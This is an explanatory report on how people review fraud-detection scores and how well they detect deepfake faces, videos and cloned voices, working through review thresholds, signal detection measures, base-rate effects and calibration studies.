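# Human oversight of automated fraud decisions: recognising deepfakes, using explanations and overriding the system

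## How an automated fraud decision reaches a person

Human oversight of automated fraud decisions means that people decide or check some of the cases that fraud-detection software has already scored. Banks, online merchants and benefit agencies handle far more payments, applications and claims than their staff could read. So they run each case through a statistical model built from past cases to get a fraud score, a number that estimates how likely the case is to be fraud. Most cases then pass or fail without human review. The rest go to a reviewer, which here means anyone who decides a case after seeing a system's output. A reviewer who does this for a living is a fraud analyst.

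Software screens payments before people review them mainly because fraud is rare. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025), reporting jointly with the European Central Bank, put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at about 0.002% of the value of all transactions in 2024, or €2 in every €100,000. That still came to €4.2 billion, up from €3.5 billion the year before. People cannot check every payment to find the few that are fraudulent, but software can pick out a small number for them to review.

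The reviewer's job is to catch the software's mistakes, but it is not clear that people can. The evidence may include a deepfake, which is an image, voice recording or video made or altered with AI to pass for a real person. Synthetic media is the general term for such material. The software's score, and any explanation shown with it, may also sway the reviewer towards the answer they are meant to check.

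### One card payment, from score to outcome

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large, unnamed online merchant screens orders for fraud. The merchant uses a random forest, a model that combines the answers of many decision trees, to give each order a score between 0 and 1000. The system automatically approves orders that score below 500 and declines those that score above 617. Orders that score between the two figures fall into the review band and wait for an analyst.

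In the merchant's data, which cover eight weeks in the autumn of 2019, 82.1% of transactions scored below 500 and 3.2% scored above 617. Based on scores alone, the system would approve the first group, decline the second and send the remaining 14.7%, which fall in the band, to a person. The merchant also has house rules that send some orders outside the band to review. These made up 6.2% of transactions.

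*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) sets out a decision rule for a fraud score S with a lower threshold L and an upper threshold H. The system approves the payment when S ≤ L, sends it to review when L < S < H, and blocks it when S ≥ H. Automatic approval is a mistake when the payment was fraudulent, and automatic blocking is a mistake when it was honest. Analysts normally see neither mistake, because they review only the cases where the model is unsure, which are not the same as the cases where it is wrong. An order on a stolen card that scores at or below L is approved, however good the analysts are.

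Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, tested a variant with an extra stage. Uncertain cases go first to an AI agent, a language model that gathers evidence on each case and writes a verdict. A further rule then determines which of these cases a person should see.

At the merchant, the analyst sees a page showing the billing and shipping addresses, the items in the basket, the location of the customer's internet connection, the type of browser and device, and the history of the card or account. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study at the same retailer, also mentions the billing email and the time since the last transaction. The analysts described their work as building a mental picture of the purchase from these details. For example, an expensive phone looks suspicious if it was ordered from a device the account has never used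 and is going to a new address, but ordinary if it is going to the cardholder's home.

The analyst can approve the order, decline it or escalate it. An escalated order goes to a more senior analyst, who does more research or asks the customer whether they made the purchase. Escalation usually produces the right answer, but it is slow. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted each escalation as ten minutes, after talking to the analysts. Analysts in the earlier study averaged a minute or less per decision.

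Approvals and refusals can each be right or wrong, and the four outcomes cost the merchant very different amounts:

- An honest order that goes through (a true negative) earns the sale and perhaps a returning customer.
- A fraudulent order that the analyst declines (a true positive) earns nothing and costs nothing.
- A fraudulent order that the analyst approves (a false negative) comes back as a dispute. The real cardholder gets the money back, and the merchant has lost the goods and owes the card processors a surcharge. A shop that lets this happen often will attract more thieves and risks penalties.
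- An honest order that the analyst declines (a false positive) may still end in a sale if the customer tries another card. It may also drive the customer away for good.

Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated the cost of each kind of error. On a $100 order, they count a missed fraud as a loss of $300. They count a refused honest order as a loss of $80, based on a 50% chance of losing the $100 sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth $300. Declining an order therefore costs less on average than accepting it once the chance of fraud passes 80/380, or about 21%. These weights are rough. The researchers could not tell from the data how often a refused customer pays some other way, so they assumed a 50% chance.

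The analyst does not find out straight away which of the four it was. Deng points out that outcomes arrive later, through investigations, disputes and chargebacks (reversals of card payments after a dispute), and that the decision itself affects which outcomes ever come to light. A fraud that the analyst approved will probably lead to a chargeback, but an honest order that the analyst declined will not, so an overcautious analyst may keep declining honest orders for a long time without finding out.

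These teams have little spare capacity. Sharma cites an industry estimate that staff who fight financial crime spend around 27% of their working hours on false alerts. In the survey for the Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), 52% of senior fraud professionals expected spending on fraud staff to stay flat or fall over the next two years, while 56% expected to spend more on tools.

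### Where a face or a voice comes in

That process involves no face or voice unless an escalation ends in a telephone call. People encounter deepfakes at three other points: remote identity checks, calls to a bank, and instructions to an employee to make a payment.

Banks use remote identity checks to open accounts without a branch visit. The applicant sends a picture of a passport or identity card, then a selfie, and face recognition software compares the two. In March 2026 a court in Amsterdam heard that a man had passed this check at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO with doctored images of his own face. According to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026), some of the identity documents came from social media, and others from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat and sent copies of their papers. He told the court that he knew nothing about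 any deepfakes. In June he received thirty months in prison, six of them suspended. The broadcaster NOS, in an item republished in Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026), put the number of accounts at 47 rather than 46.

The bank began to investigate the fraudster because one of his applications paired a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man. Anyone who compared the two pictures could have noticed the mismatch without being skilled at recognising deepfakes.

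A call to a bank is harder, because the employee has to decide while the other person is talking. The caller claims to be a customer and wants a new password, a higher limit, or the release of a payment that the fraud system has held. A clone of the customer's voice makes the claim more convincing, and CaraComp's *Deepfake Attack* (2026), an article from a seller of face recognition software, says a few seconds of audio are enough to make one. On a video call, the employee also has to judge the face. The merchant's senior analysts could have the same problem when they phone a customer, because the thief will answer if the thief supplied the number on the order.

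An employee may also get an urgent request to make a payment from someone whose voice or face seems to belong to a director, a colleague or a known client. CaraComp attributes a €95 million loss at the bank Fideuram to a cloned voice and a bank transfer. A fraud score may be a weak safeguard here, since the authorised employee makes the payment on the usual computer with the correct password. The EBA classes the wider problem as manipulation of payers, which it lists among the types of fraud that are increasing. Strong customer authentication, the European requirement that payers prove who they are in two independent ways, remains effective against the frauds it was designed to stop, but it doesn't stop deceived payers, because they really are who they claim to be.

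All three tasks differ from the one at the merchant. The merchant's analyst starts from a score and compares recorded facts with one another and with the card's history. The bank employee or accounts clerk has to judge whether a person is who they appear to be, often live and often with no score or warning. Strictly speaking, such an employee becomes a reviewer only when a deepfake detector or some other system shows them a result. Skill at one of these jobs is little evidence of skill at the other, and someone who is good at recognising cloned voices may not know what a suspicious delivery address looks like.

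### Words for being right and wrong

Suppose the merchant's analysts decide all 1,470 orders in the band and escalate none. About 15% of reviewed orders are fraudulent (the base rate), so the band contains roughly 220 fraudulent orders and 1,250 legitimate ones. If the analysts decline 110 of the fraudulent orders, their catch rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is 50%. If they also decline 125 of the legitimate orders, their false alarm rate is 10%.

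The usefulness of those two figures depends on the base rate, the share of cases that are fraud. In the example, the analysts decline 235 orders and are right about 110 of them, nearly half. Fraud is much rarer in PaySim, the simulated set of mobile-money transactions that Sharma used, where 8,213 of 6,362,620 transactions (0.129%) are fraudulent. At that rate, about 13 of every 10,000 cases would be fraud. The same analysts, with the same two rates, would catch six or seven of them and stop about 1,000 honest customers, so fewer than one in 150 of their declines would be right. The share of fraud in an experiment's sample matters for the same reason. Jesus and colleagues showed their analysts a sample that was half fraud, while Amarasinghe and colleagues used one with the merchant's own rate of 15%.

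Other terms describe what a reviewer does with the system's advice. An override is a decision against the system's recommendation, such as approving an order that the system has flagged as fraud. Whether an override is a good thing depends on who was right:

| | The reviewer follows the system | The reviewer overrides the system |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is right** | Appropriate reliance: the system flags an order on a stolen card, and the analyst declines it. | Underreliance, through a detrimental override: the system flags an order on a stolen card, and the analyst approves it. |
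| **The system is wrong** | Overreliance: the system flags an honest order for a present, and the analyst declines it. | Appropriate reliance, through a corrective override: the system flags an honest order for a present, and the analyst approves it. |

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without checking it enough, and it is one source of overreliance. An analyst who declines every order that scores above 600 without opening the card's history shows this bias, even when the score is right.

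In the review band, the merchant's score arrives without a verdict because the model's output was too uncertain for an automatic decision. An analyst who sees a score of 610 has to infer a recommendation from it, and two analysts may infer different ones. This makes overrides harder to count than in cases where the system recommends a specific decision.

A reviewer's value depends on whether they can see what the system missed, and whether the score, warning or explanation it shows helps or hinders them. For example, a legitimate order might score 610, with a feature attribution beside it, which lists the inputs that pushed the score up or down and by how much. The first item on the list is a mismatch between the billing and shipping addresses. One analyst might notice gift wrapping in the basket, realise that the main reason for the high score is a poor one, and approve the order. Another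 might find the same reason sensible and decline the order with more confidence than before. Only experiments can show which reaction is more common, and few of them involve professionals. The merchant's whole team of three analysts took part in both studies.

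## How well people tell synthetic faces, voices and video from real ones

Researchers have run dozens of experiments on how well people can tell deepfakes from the real thing. Volunteers usually look at or listen to a mix of genuine and synthetic items and call each one real or fake. On average they get a little over half right. That figure is hard to interpret because it combines how well people can tell the items apart with how readily they call anything fake, and these matter separately in fraud work.

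### Skill and habit

Overall accuracy doesn't show which kinds of mistakes people make. On a test where half the items are fake, a volunteer who always answers "real" scores 50%, and so, on average, does one who tosses a coin. At a bank, the first would let in every impostor but never stop an honest customer, while the second would stop about half of each group. The catch rate (the share of fakes called fake) and the false alarm rate (the share of real items called fake) show this difference. Both are 0% for the first volunteer and average 50% for the second.

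Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, found a milder form of the same habit among 2,203 students at the University of Florida, who each rated 200 faces from 1 (fake) to 10 (real). Half the faces were photographs of real people, and half came from StyleGAN2, an image generator from 2020. The researchers had removed any generated faces with visible flaws. Overall accuracy was 49%, close to chance. The students correctly judged 67% of the real faces, a false alarm rate of 33%, but only 31% of the fake ones, which is their catch rate.

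Psychologists separate skill from habit with signal detection theory. They assume that each item leaves the viewer with an impression of how fake it looks, and that the impressions from real and fake items form two overlapping bell curves. The viewer answers "fake" whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between them. With H for the catch rate and F for the false alarm rate:

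d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the viewer cannot tell real from fake. A viewer with a d′ of 1 and no bias would catch 69% of fakes and wrongly flag 31% of genuine items. A positive c means the viewer leans towards answering "real", and a negative c means they lean towards "fake".

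For the Florida faces, z(31%) is about −0.50 and z(33%) is about −0.44:

d′ = −0.50 − (−0.44) = −0.06

c = −½ × (−0.50 − 0.44) = 0.47

As a group, the students showed no measurable skill at telling real faces from fake ones, and they clearly tended to answer "real". They called about a third of the faces fake, and this proportion was almost the same for real and fake faces. If a manager told these students to be more suspicious, their catch rate would rise, but with d′ near zero their false alarm rate would rise just as fast.

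Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which uses the whole ten-point scale. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real face gets a higher "real" rating than a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing would give 0.5. The students averaged 0.53, with individual scores from 0.31 to 0.92. A score of 0.92 over 200 faces is too high to be luck, so a few people probably can tell real faces from fake ones. But nothing the researchers measured, including analytical thinking, mood and familiarity with the internet, predicted who they were.

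### Two meta-analyses

The Florida result is fairly typical. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. It included only studies that used high-quality deepfakes, and covered synthetic text as well as images, sound and video.

| Medium | Pooled accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
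| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% | 8 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% | 15 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% | 26 |
| All media | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% | 67 |

All these intervals include 50%. An earlier version of the paper, *As good as chance*, described performance as "consistently at chance level" across all four media, which is a stronger claim than the data support. An interval from 49% to 62% is consistent with both guessing and modest skill, and the interval for audio is so wide that it rules out very little.

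Diel and colleagues also calculated an odds ratio of 0.64, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.79, which they translate into a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake. (Odds of 0.64 to 1 equal a probability of 0.64/1.64, or 39%.) The chance was 45% for audio, 40% for video and text, and 35% for images. These figures are compatible with an accuracy above 50% if people answer "real" more often than "fake", because accuracy also counts the genuine items, and people who usually answer "real" get most of those right.

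In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) combined 51 experiments from 36 studies, all on still faces, with 13,197 participants. They found an average accuracy of 56.1% and concluded that people perform above chance, which Diel and colleagues could not conclude. The two results are closer than this difference suggests, because 56.1% lies well inside the earlier interval for images. Stockner and colleagues also found that people judge real faces more accurately than fake ones, as would happen if people tended to answer "real".

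Results varied widely around the 56% average with the year of publication, the kind of deepfake, the quality of the study and the way participants gave their answers. A particular group of reviewers facing a particular kind of fake may therefore score higher or lower. Still, only a very unusual group would be accurate enough to serve as a dependable check on identity photos.

### Moving faces

People do somewhat better when the face moves. In their second experiment, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues showed 1,901 students 70 ten-second clips of people talking to a camera. Half the clips were genuine and half had an altered face, and about half the students watched without sound. The students caught 50% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 25% of the genuine clips, for an accuracy of 63%. That works out at a d′ of 0.67, which indicates some skill this time, and a c of 0.34, which indicates that they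 still leaned towards answering "real".

Software showed the opposite pattern. A ready-made detector from earlier work classified 97% of the still faces correctly. On video, the better of two other detectors scored 49%. It flagged 83% of the fakes but also 86% of the genuine clips, so it was strongly biased towards "fake", whereas the students tended to answer "real". In the University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans*, the psychologist Brian Cahill, a co-author, attributed the students' success to the richer information in a video. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test which details the students used.

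The students' win over the software is limited evidence of human skill. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues excluded detectors trained on the same collection of videos, so that no detector had an unfair advantage. They acknowledge that this may have kept the software below its best. The results show only that two older detectors did badly on unfamiliar clips and that students did a little better than chance. A bank could not assume from this that its staff would beat the detector it actually uses.

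Students who scored higher on analytical thinking, used technology more confidently or were in a less cheerful mood did better on the videos. All the traits together, along with age, gender and whether the clip had sound, explained only about 10% of the differences between students, which is too little to help an employer choose reviewers.

Newer fakes are harder to spot. Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, tested 271 online volunteers and ten detectors on silent five-second clips from several generations of software. Each volunteer rated 20 clips out of a pool of 320, and the researchers averaged the ratings for each clip, from about 17 people, before scoring them. These averaged ratings gave an AUC of 0.93, while no detector averaged more than 0.73. Averaging removes most individual mistakes, so the 0.93 probably overstates how well one person, such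 as an employee on a video call, can spot a fake.

The averaging also explains a d′ of about 7, far higher than any in the experiments on individuals. In six of the seven comparisons, the averaged ratings produced no false alarms. Since z(0) is minus infinity, the size of d′ then depends on the small number substituted for zero.

Even this crowd caught only 47.5% of the fakes from the most advanced group of generators, compared with 95% or more from two others. It also did better on high-resolution clips, where its AUC was more than eight points higher (on a scale of 100) than on low-resolution ones. Judging a face over a poor connection is therefore likely to be harder, and a fraudster can easily arrange a poor connection.

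### Voices

For a bank's phone staff, the relevant fake is usually a clone of a particular customer's voice. Listeners did fairly well in older experiments. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a large online test in English and Mandarin in which listeners spotted deepfakes about 73% of the time. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) list three earlier experiments with accuracies between 70% and 80%, but point out that none used the best commercial software.

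Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, the service used to make a fake telephone message from President Biden that reached New Hampshire voters in January 2024. Three hundred listeners heard one clip at a time and called it real or AI-generated. They correctly judged 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, so their false alarm rate was 32.6%. Those averages give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.73 and a response bias (c) of about 0.09, which means the listeners had a little skill at telling the two apart and almost no bias towards either answer.

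Another 304 listeners heard two clips and decided whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some of the voices might be synthetic. When one clip was a real speaker and the other was a clone of that speaker's voice, listeners answered "same" about 80% of the time. With two real people whose voices were similar, the typical listener answered "same" in only 11% of cases, so listeners were not simply agreeing to everything. This task is closer to that of an accounts clerk who hears what sounds like the director, although a clerk may know the director's voice much better than these listeners knew the speakers.

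Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used the same company's software and found that listeners did worse. Fifty British listeners caught 42% of the clones and wrongly flagged 38% of the real voices. Their average d′ was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. When 50 more people took a similar test, d′ was 0.13. Listeners recognised generic synthetic voices, which do not copy anyone, much more easily, with a d′ of 1.30 in the first test.

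The two teams probably got different results on clones largely because they used different recordings. Lavan and colleagues used short sentences read aloud and removed breaths, background noise and hesitations from every clip. They also gave the software about four minutes of each speaker to learn from. Barrington and colleagues gave it only two short recordings, and they included some spontaneous speech in their test. Every listener correctly identified the same six clips, all of real people, which contained mouth clicks, background noise and plenty of "um" and "ah". However, background noise did not help listeners in general, and on an ordinary phone line it is not evidence that a caller is honest.

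Lavan and colleagues also found that listeners mistook real voices for synthetic ones more often when the synthetic voices they heard were clones, which matters for any queue of calls. Two experiments used the same 40 human recordings. Listeners called 81% of these recordings human when they heard them alongside generic synthetic voices, but only 62% when they heard them alongside clones. The false alarm rate, meaning the share of real voices judged synthetic, therefore doubled from 19% to 38%.

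People may be losing the habit of answering "real" when they judge voices. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a study of 1,768 listeners and 138 ways of producing fake speech, found that people judged real recordings less accurately than most categories of fake. The researchers describe this as a shift towards scepticism. Fake speech from commercial services was among the hardest to detect. If bank staff become similarly sceptical, they will catch more cloned voices partly because they doubt more people, including some customers with genuine, urgent requests.

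Detection rates were much lower in a harder version of the task. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 American listeners to mark the synthetic parts of 20 clips, which were real, synthetic or a mixture. Listeners marked 19.4% of the synthetic speech and 7.1% of the real speech, measured in slices of a fifth of a second. In wholly synthetic clips, they marked only 8.3%. These figures are not directly comparable with the other detection rates, because marking nothing in effect meant answering "real", and a listener who suspected a whole clip could mark only one odd word.

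Listeners in that study rated the synthetic clips as lower in quality than the real ones, so they noticed some difference but did not use it to identify the fakes. Instructions that warned of a malicious attacker did not reliably change how many fakes they caught, compared with instructions that praised a promising new technology. A general warning that fraudsters use cloned voices may likewise do little to help a bank's staff detect them.

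There is little evidence on who is best at telling synthetic voices from real ones. The 2026 survey cites an online game in which native speakers of the language did better than others, older people did worse, and experience in information technology did not help. Barrington and colleagues, however, found no effect of listeners' age. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, people who rated themselves as technology experts did slightly better, with a median score of 72% against about 67% for everyone else. The language effect may matter more in practice, because many call centres employ people who work in a second language.

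### When only one photo in a hundred is fake

Most of these experiments contained as many fakes as genuine items, or nearly so. A bank's queue is nothing like that. Suppose that reviewers look at 10,000 identity photos and that 1% of them are fake, which gives 100 fakes and 9,900 genuine photos. The 1% is only an illustration. An overall accuracy, such as the 53% that Diel and colleagues give for images, is no use in this calculation, because it does not separate the two kinds of error. The Florida rates for still faces do:

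Fakes caught: 100 × 31% = 31

Genuine customers flagged: 9,900 × 33% = 3,267

The reviewers would flag 3,298 photos, of which fewer than one in a hundred would be fake. The bank would do just as well by picking 3,298 photos at random. The reviewers would also miss 69 fakes.

The reviewers would be right about 31 fakes and 6,633 genuine photos, or 67% of the total. That is higher than their accuracy in the laboratory, although their skill would be the same. A reviewer who approved everything without looking would score 99%, so an employer who judges reviewers by accuracy will reward those who never flag anyone.

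The general formula for the share of flags that are right, with p for the base rate, is:

(H × p) / (H × p + F × (1 − p))

The next table applies it to four of the experiments, as if each group of volunteers had judged 10,000 items, 100 of them fake.

| Experiment | Fakes caught | Genuine items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still faces (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | 31 | 3,267 | 0.9% |
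| Video (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | 50 | 2,475 | 2.0% |
| Voice clones (Barrington and colleagues) | 61 | 3,227 | 1.8% |
| Voice clones (Lavan and colleagues, first test) | 42 | 3,762 | 1.1% |

A bank that had to investigate 2,500 honest customers to catch 50 impostors would soon tell its reviewers to flag only the cases they felt sure about. Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of the effect. With the Florida students' best d′, 0.67 on video, reviewers who flagged only 1% of genuine customers would catch about 5% of impostors. They would stop 99 honest customers and five impostors, and miss the other 95 impostors.

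That calculation assumes that the two bell curves have the same shape, which is only roughly true of real people, but its conclusion would hold even if the estimate were off by a good deal. With a base rate of 1% and a catch rate of 50%, the false alarm rate must be about 0.5% or lower for even half the flags to be right. Volunteers tested individually had far higher false alarm rates on average.

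A higher base rate would help, provided the reviewers have some skill. If software had already picked out the suspicious cases, so that 15% of the queue was fake (the merchant's base rate for fraud), reviewers who did as well as the Florida students did on video would be right in about a quarter of their flags. If they did only as well as the students did on still faces, 14% of their flags would be right, slightly worse than flagging at random.

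### From volunteers to fraud staff

All of these numbers come from people who knew they were in a test, and most had been explicitly told to look for fakes. Barrington and colleagues expect listeners to be easier to fool in ordinary life, when they are thinking about other things. A bank employee on the phone, for example, is also trying to find an account, follow a script and be polite.

The fakes were also often old. The Florida faces came from a 2020 generator and the Florida videos from a 2020 public collection, and Diel and colleagues finished their search for studies in October 2024. The software has improved since. Fraudsters can also make twenty versions of a selfie and submit the best, whereas an experiment usually averages over good and bad fakes. Both points suggest that the laboratory results overstate how well people detect fakes in fraud work.

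Other differences point the other way, since volunteers typically had a few seconds of material and nothing else to go on. In the study by Barrington and colleagues, clips averaged 5.4 seconds, and listeners did better with longer clips and with spontaneous speech. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted speech and 76.7% for unscripted answers. Barrington and colleagues suggest that people who suspect a clone should keep the caller talking and ask open questions.

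That advice is sensible, but the experiment did not test it. The listeners heard recordings and could not ask questions, and the clones only recited transcripts of what the real speakers had said. In a real call, the fraudster has to invent the answers, which may give them away regardless of how the voice sounds. But a fraudster who sounds relaxed and has researched the customer may become more convincing with every answer. None of these studies put a listener in a live conversation with a clone.

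Reviewers of identity photos also have more to go on than a single face. They can compare the selfie with the document, as in the Amsterdam case, and the document with the application. The experiments on still faces excluded these comparisons to measure perception alone. They are good evidence that staff should not rely on a face looking real, but weak evidence about how often a complete identity check fails.

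The biggest gap in the evidence is that few published studies have tested identity-check or bank staff. The participants were students and online volunteers. Unusual ability may help. In an Australian test of 125 people reported by TechSpot, 36 "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at remembering faces, did better than the rest, who barely beat chance. It is less clear whether ordinary practice helps. A member of staff who has checked thousands of selfies may have learned what a fake looks like, but may equally have learned to answer "real", because nearly all of those selfies were genuine.

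## Overconfidence, and what training and feedback change

A reviewer who knows they can't tell a fake face from a real one can escalate the case, ask for another document or call the customer back, but one who feels sure has no reason to. In most deepfake experiments people are overconfident, though not in every respect or on every test. Short training sessions make some people better at spotting fakes, at least the kinds that the training covers. These studies also tested volunteers, not fraud staff.

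### Measuring confidence

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. When well-calibrated people say they are 70% sure, they are right about 70% of the time. If there are only two possible answers, confidence runs from 50%, a guess, to 100%.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0:

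Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − result)²

Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0. Someone who says "50%" every time scores 0.25, whatever the right answers are.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares groups of answers instead of single ones. Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, set out the usual method. The researcher sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

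ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share right in group − average confidence in group|

Suppose three reviewers each judge 20 photos and get 12 right, so that all three have an accuracy of 60%.

| Reviewer | Confidence and results | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% sure of ten photos, right on 6; 60% sure of the other ten, right on 6 | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| Ben | 60% sure of all 20 photos, right on 12 | 0 | 0.240 |
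| Carla | 70% sure of ten photos, right on 7; 50% sure of the other ten, right on 5 | 0 | 0.230 |

Anna's ECE is ½ × |0.6 − 0.9| + ½ × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.15. Her Brier score is worse than the 0.25 she would get by saying "50%" every time, mainly because each wrong answer at 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum.

Ben and Carla are both perfectly calibrated, but Ben is equally confident about every photo, so only Carla's confidence would help a manager decide which photos need a second look. Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't measure this difference, but the Brier score reflects it slightly.

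### Three claims about overconfidence

People often sum up this research by saying that we overestimate our ability to spot deepfakes. That can mean any of three things:

- People rate their general ability too highly.
- People are too sure of single answers.
- People's confidence does not track their accuracy, so they feel as sure when they are wrong as when they are right.

Each can be true without the others. For example, Anna is too sure of half her answers, but she might still guess correctly that she got 12 out of 20.

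In an early experiment reported in *Fooled twice*, Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021) showed 210 people, mostly British, 16 videos of about ten seconds and told them that half were deepfakes. After each video, participants estimated the chance that their answer was correct. At the end they estimated how many they had got right, and earned 50p if they were within one of the true number.

Participants' accuracy was 57.6%, but their confidence in single answers averaged about 78%, so they were overconfident by roughly 20 percentage points. They overestimated their total scores much less, by an average of only about 0.18 standard deviations. The reward may explain part of the difference, since it gave participants a reason to think hard about their total but not to be careful about each confidence rating.

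Confidence also tracked accuracy poorly from one video to the next. Average accuracy ranged from 47% on the hardest video to 78% on the easiest, while average confidence stayed between 74% and 83%.

The people with the lowest scores overestimated themselves the most. Köbis and colleagues link this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the idea that the least able people are the least aware of their lack of ability. The pattern is partly arithmetic because, as the researchers acknowledge, someone who gets 4 out of 16 right has far more room to overestimate than someone who gets 14.

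Skill at recognising faces does not seem to cure overconfidence. *Too good to be true*, by Dunn, White and colleagues, describes the Australian test of 125 people, 36 of them super-recognisers. They beat a typical sample by 15%, but the other 89 participants, who were more motivated and able than average, by only 7%. Gilbert (2026) reports in the university's own account, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, that participants were consistently confident whether or not their results justified it. The researchers blame outdated knowledge. Many people have learned to look for distorted teeth or glasses that blend into the face, and the test contained no faces with obvious flaws.

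Even so, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) note in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* that the super-recognisers who were more confident in this test were also more accurate. Confidence can therefore help identify the more accurate members of a group, even when the group is overconfident on average.

How well confidence predicts accuracy seems to depend on the material. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed 110 people 40 videos with sound from each of two public collections, half of them fake. Participants' average confidence was 12 points above their accuracy on one collection and 13 points above it on the other. More confident people did somewhat better on the first collection (a correlation of 0.36), but the same participants showed no clear relationship on the second (0.09). The researchers asked for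 confidence only once per collection, after participants had seen every video twice, so the results show how people judged their overall performance, not how confident they were in each answer.

Hearing participants in a more recent experiment were not overconfident. Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *What I See is What I Hear*, tested 80 people in person on 30 clips each, half of them fake. After each clip, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to percentages from 50% (lowest) to 100% (highest).

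| Group | Number of people | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 31 | 0.022 | 0.097 |
| Cochlear implant users | 17 | 0.071 | 0.159 |
| Hard of hearing | 15 | 0.111 | 0.180 |
| Deaf | 17 | 0.139 | 0.201 |

The hearing participants were right 88% of the time, far more often than volunteers in most other experiments. This probably explains much of their good calibration, because a person with 88% accuracy can be at most 12 percentage points too confident on average. The result is a reason to doubt that overconfidence is a fixed trait, but it isn't evidence that people would be as well calibrated on harder fakes.

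The deaf participants' errors show how overconfidence can arise when evidence is missing. Some clips paired a genuine picture with a fake voice. When deaf participants were highly confident in their judgement of these clips, they wrongly accepted 68% as real, compared with 4% for hearing participants. Everything they could see was genuine. A bank employee who sees only a selfie, and not the document or the device it came from, could make the same kind of mistake.

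Across all 80 people, confidence fell on difficult clips, but by less than accuracy did. On clips participants watched once, accuracy was 93% and average confidence was equivalent to about 96%. On clips they replayed four or more times, accuracy was 65% and confidence about 78%. In a review queue, a long time spent on a case might therefore be a useful warning sign, in addition to the reviewer's stated confidence.

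### The cues people say they use

Chen and Goh asked 195 people aged 21 to 40 to each judge four videos of public figures, two real and two fake. Participants correctly identified 79% of the real videos and 72% of the fakes. Their average confidence was 3.6 out of 5 for both.

The researchers concluded that people are less well calibrated on deepfakes than on real videos, with an average ECE of 0.32 against 0.24. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because each person's ECE came from only two videos of each kind. If a group contains a single answer, its accuracy can only be 0% or 100%, so someone who is 80% sure will show a gap of at least 20 points, however well calibrated they are. ECE was almost the same for fakes (0.14) and real videos (0.13) when calculated from all 195 people's answers together.

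It isn't clear whether this group was overconfident, because that depends on how ratings are converted to percentages. On the conversion that Pasternak and colleagues used, the average rating of 3.57 means 82% confidence, which is above the group's overall accuracy of 76%. Dividing the rating by five instead gives 71%, which is below the group's accuracy.

Participants also ticked the cues they had relied on. Those who cited the look of the face correctly identified 84% of fakes and 78% of real videos, while those who cited production quality identified only 48% and 41%. People who cited the voice did better on real videos (81%) than on fakes (69%), perhaps because a natural-sounding voice reassures listeners even when it is a copy. Those who cited intuition did better on fakes (70%) than on real videos (59%).

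These figures do not prove that some cues help and others mislead. People who cited outside sources, such as fact-checks, were right less than half the time, but checking facts is unlikely to have made them less accurate. More likely, people turned to outside sources and production quality when they could not tell from the face. The effects of the different cues are also hard to separate, because participants chose from a ready-made list and in more than three-quarters of cases ticked at least one visual, one audio and one knowledge cue.

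### The claim that 0.1% of people can spot deepfakes

iProov, a company that sells face verification, announced in February 2025 that only 0.1% of people could accurately detect deepfakes. It had tested 2,000 British and American consumers on real and fake images and videos. The 0.1% are the people who got every item right, which would be about two of the 2,000.

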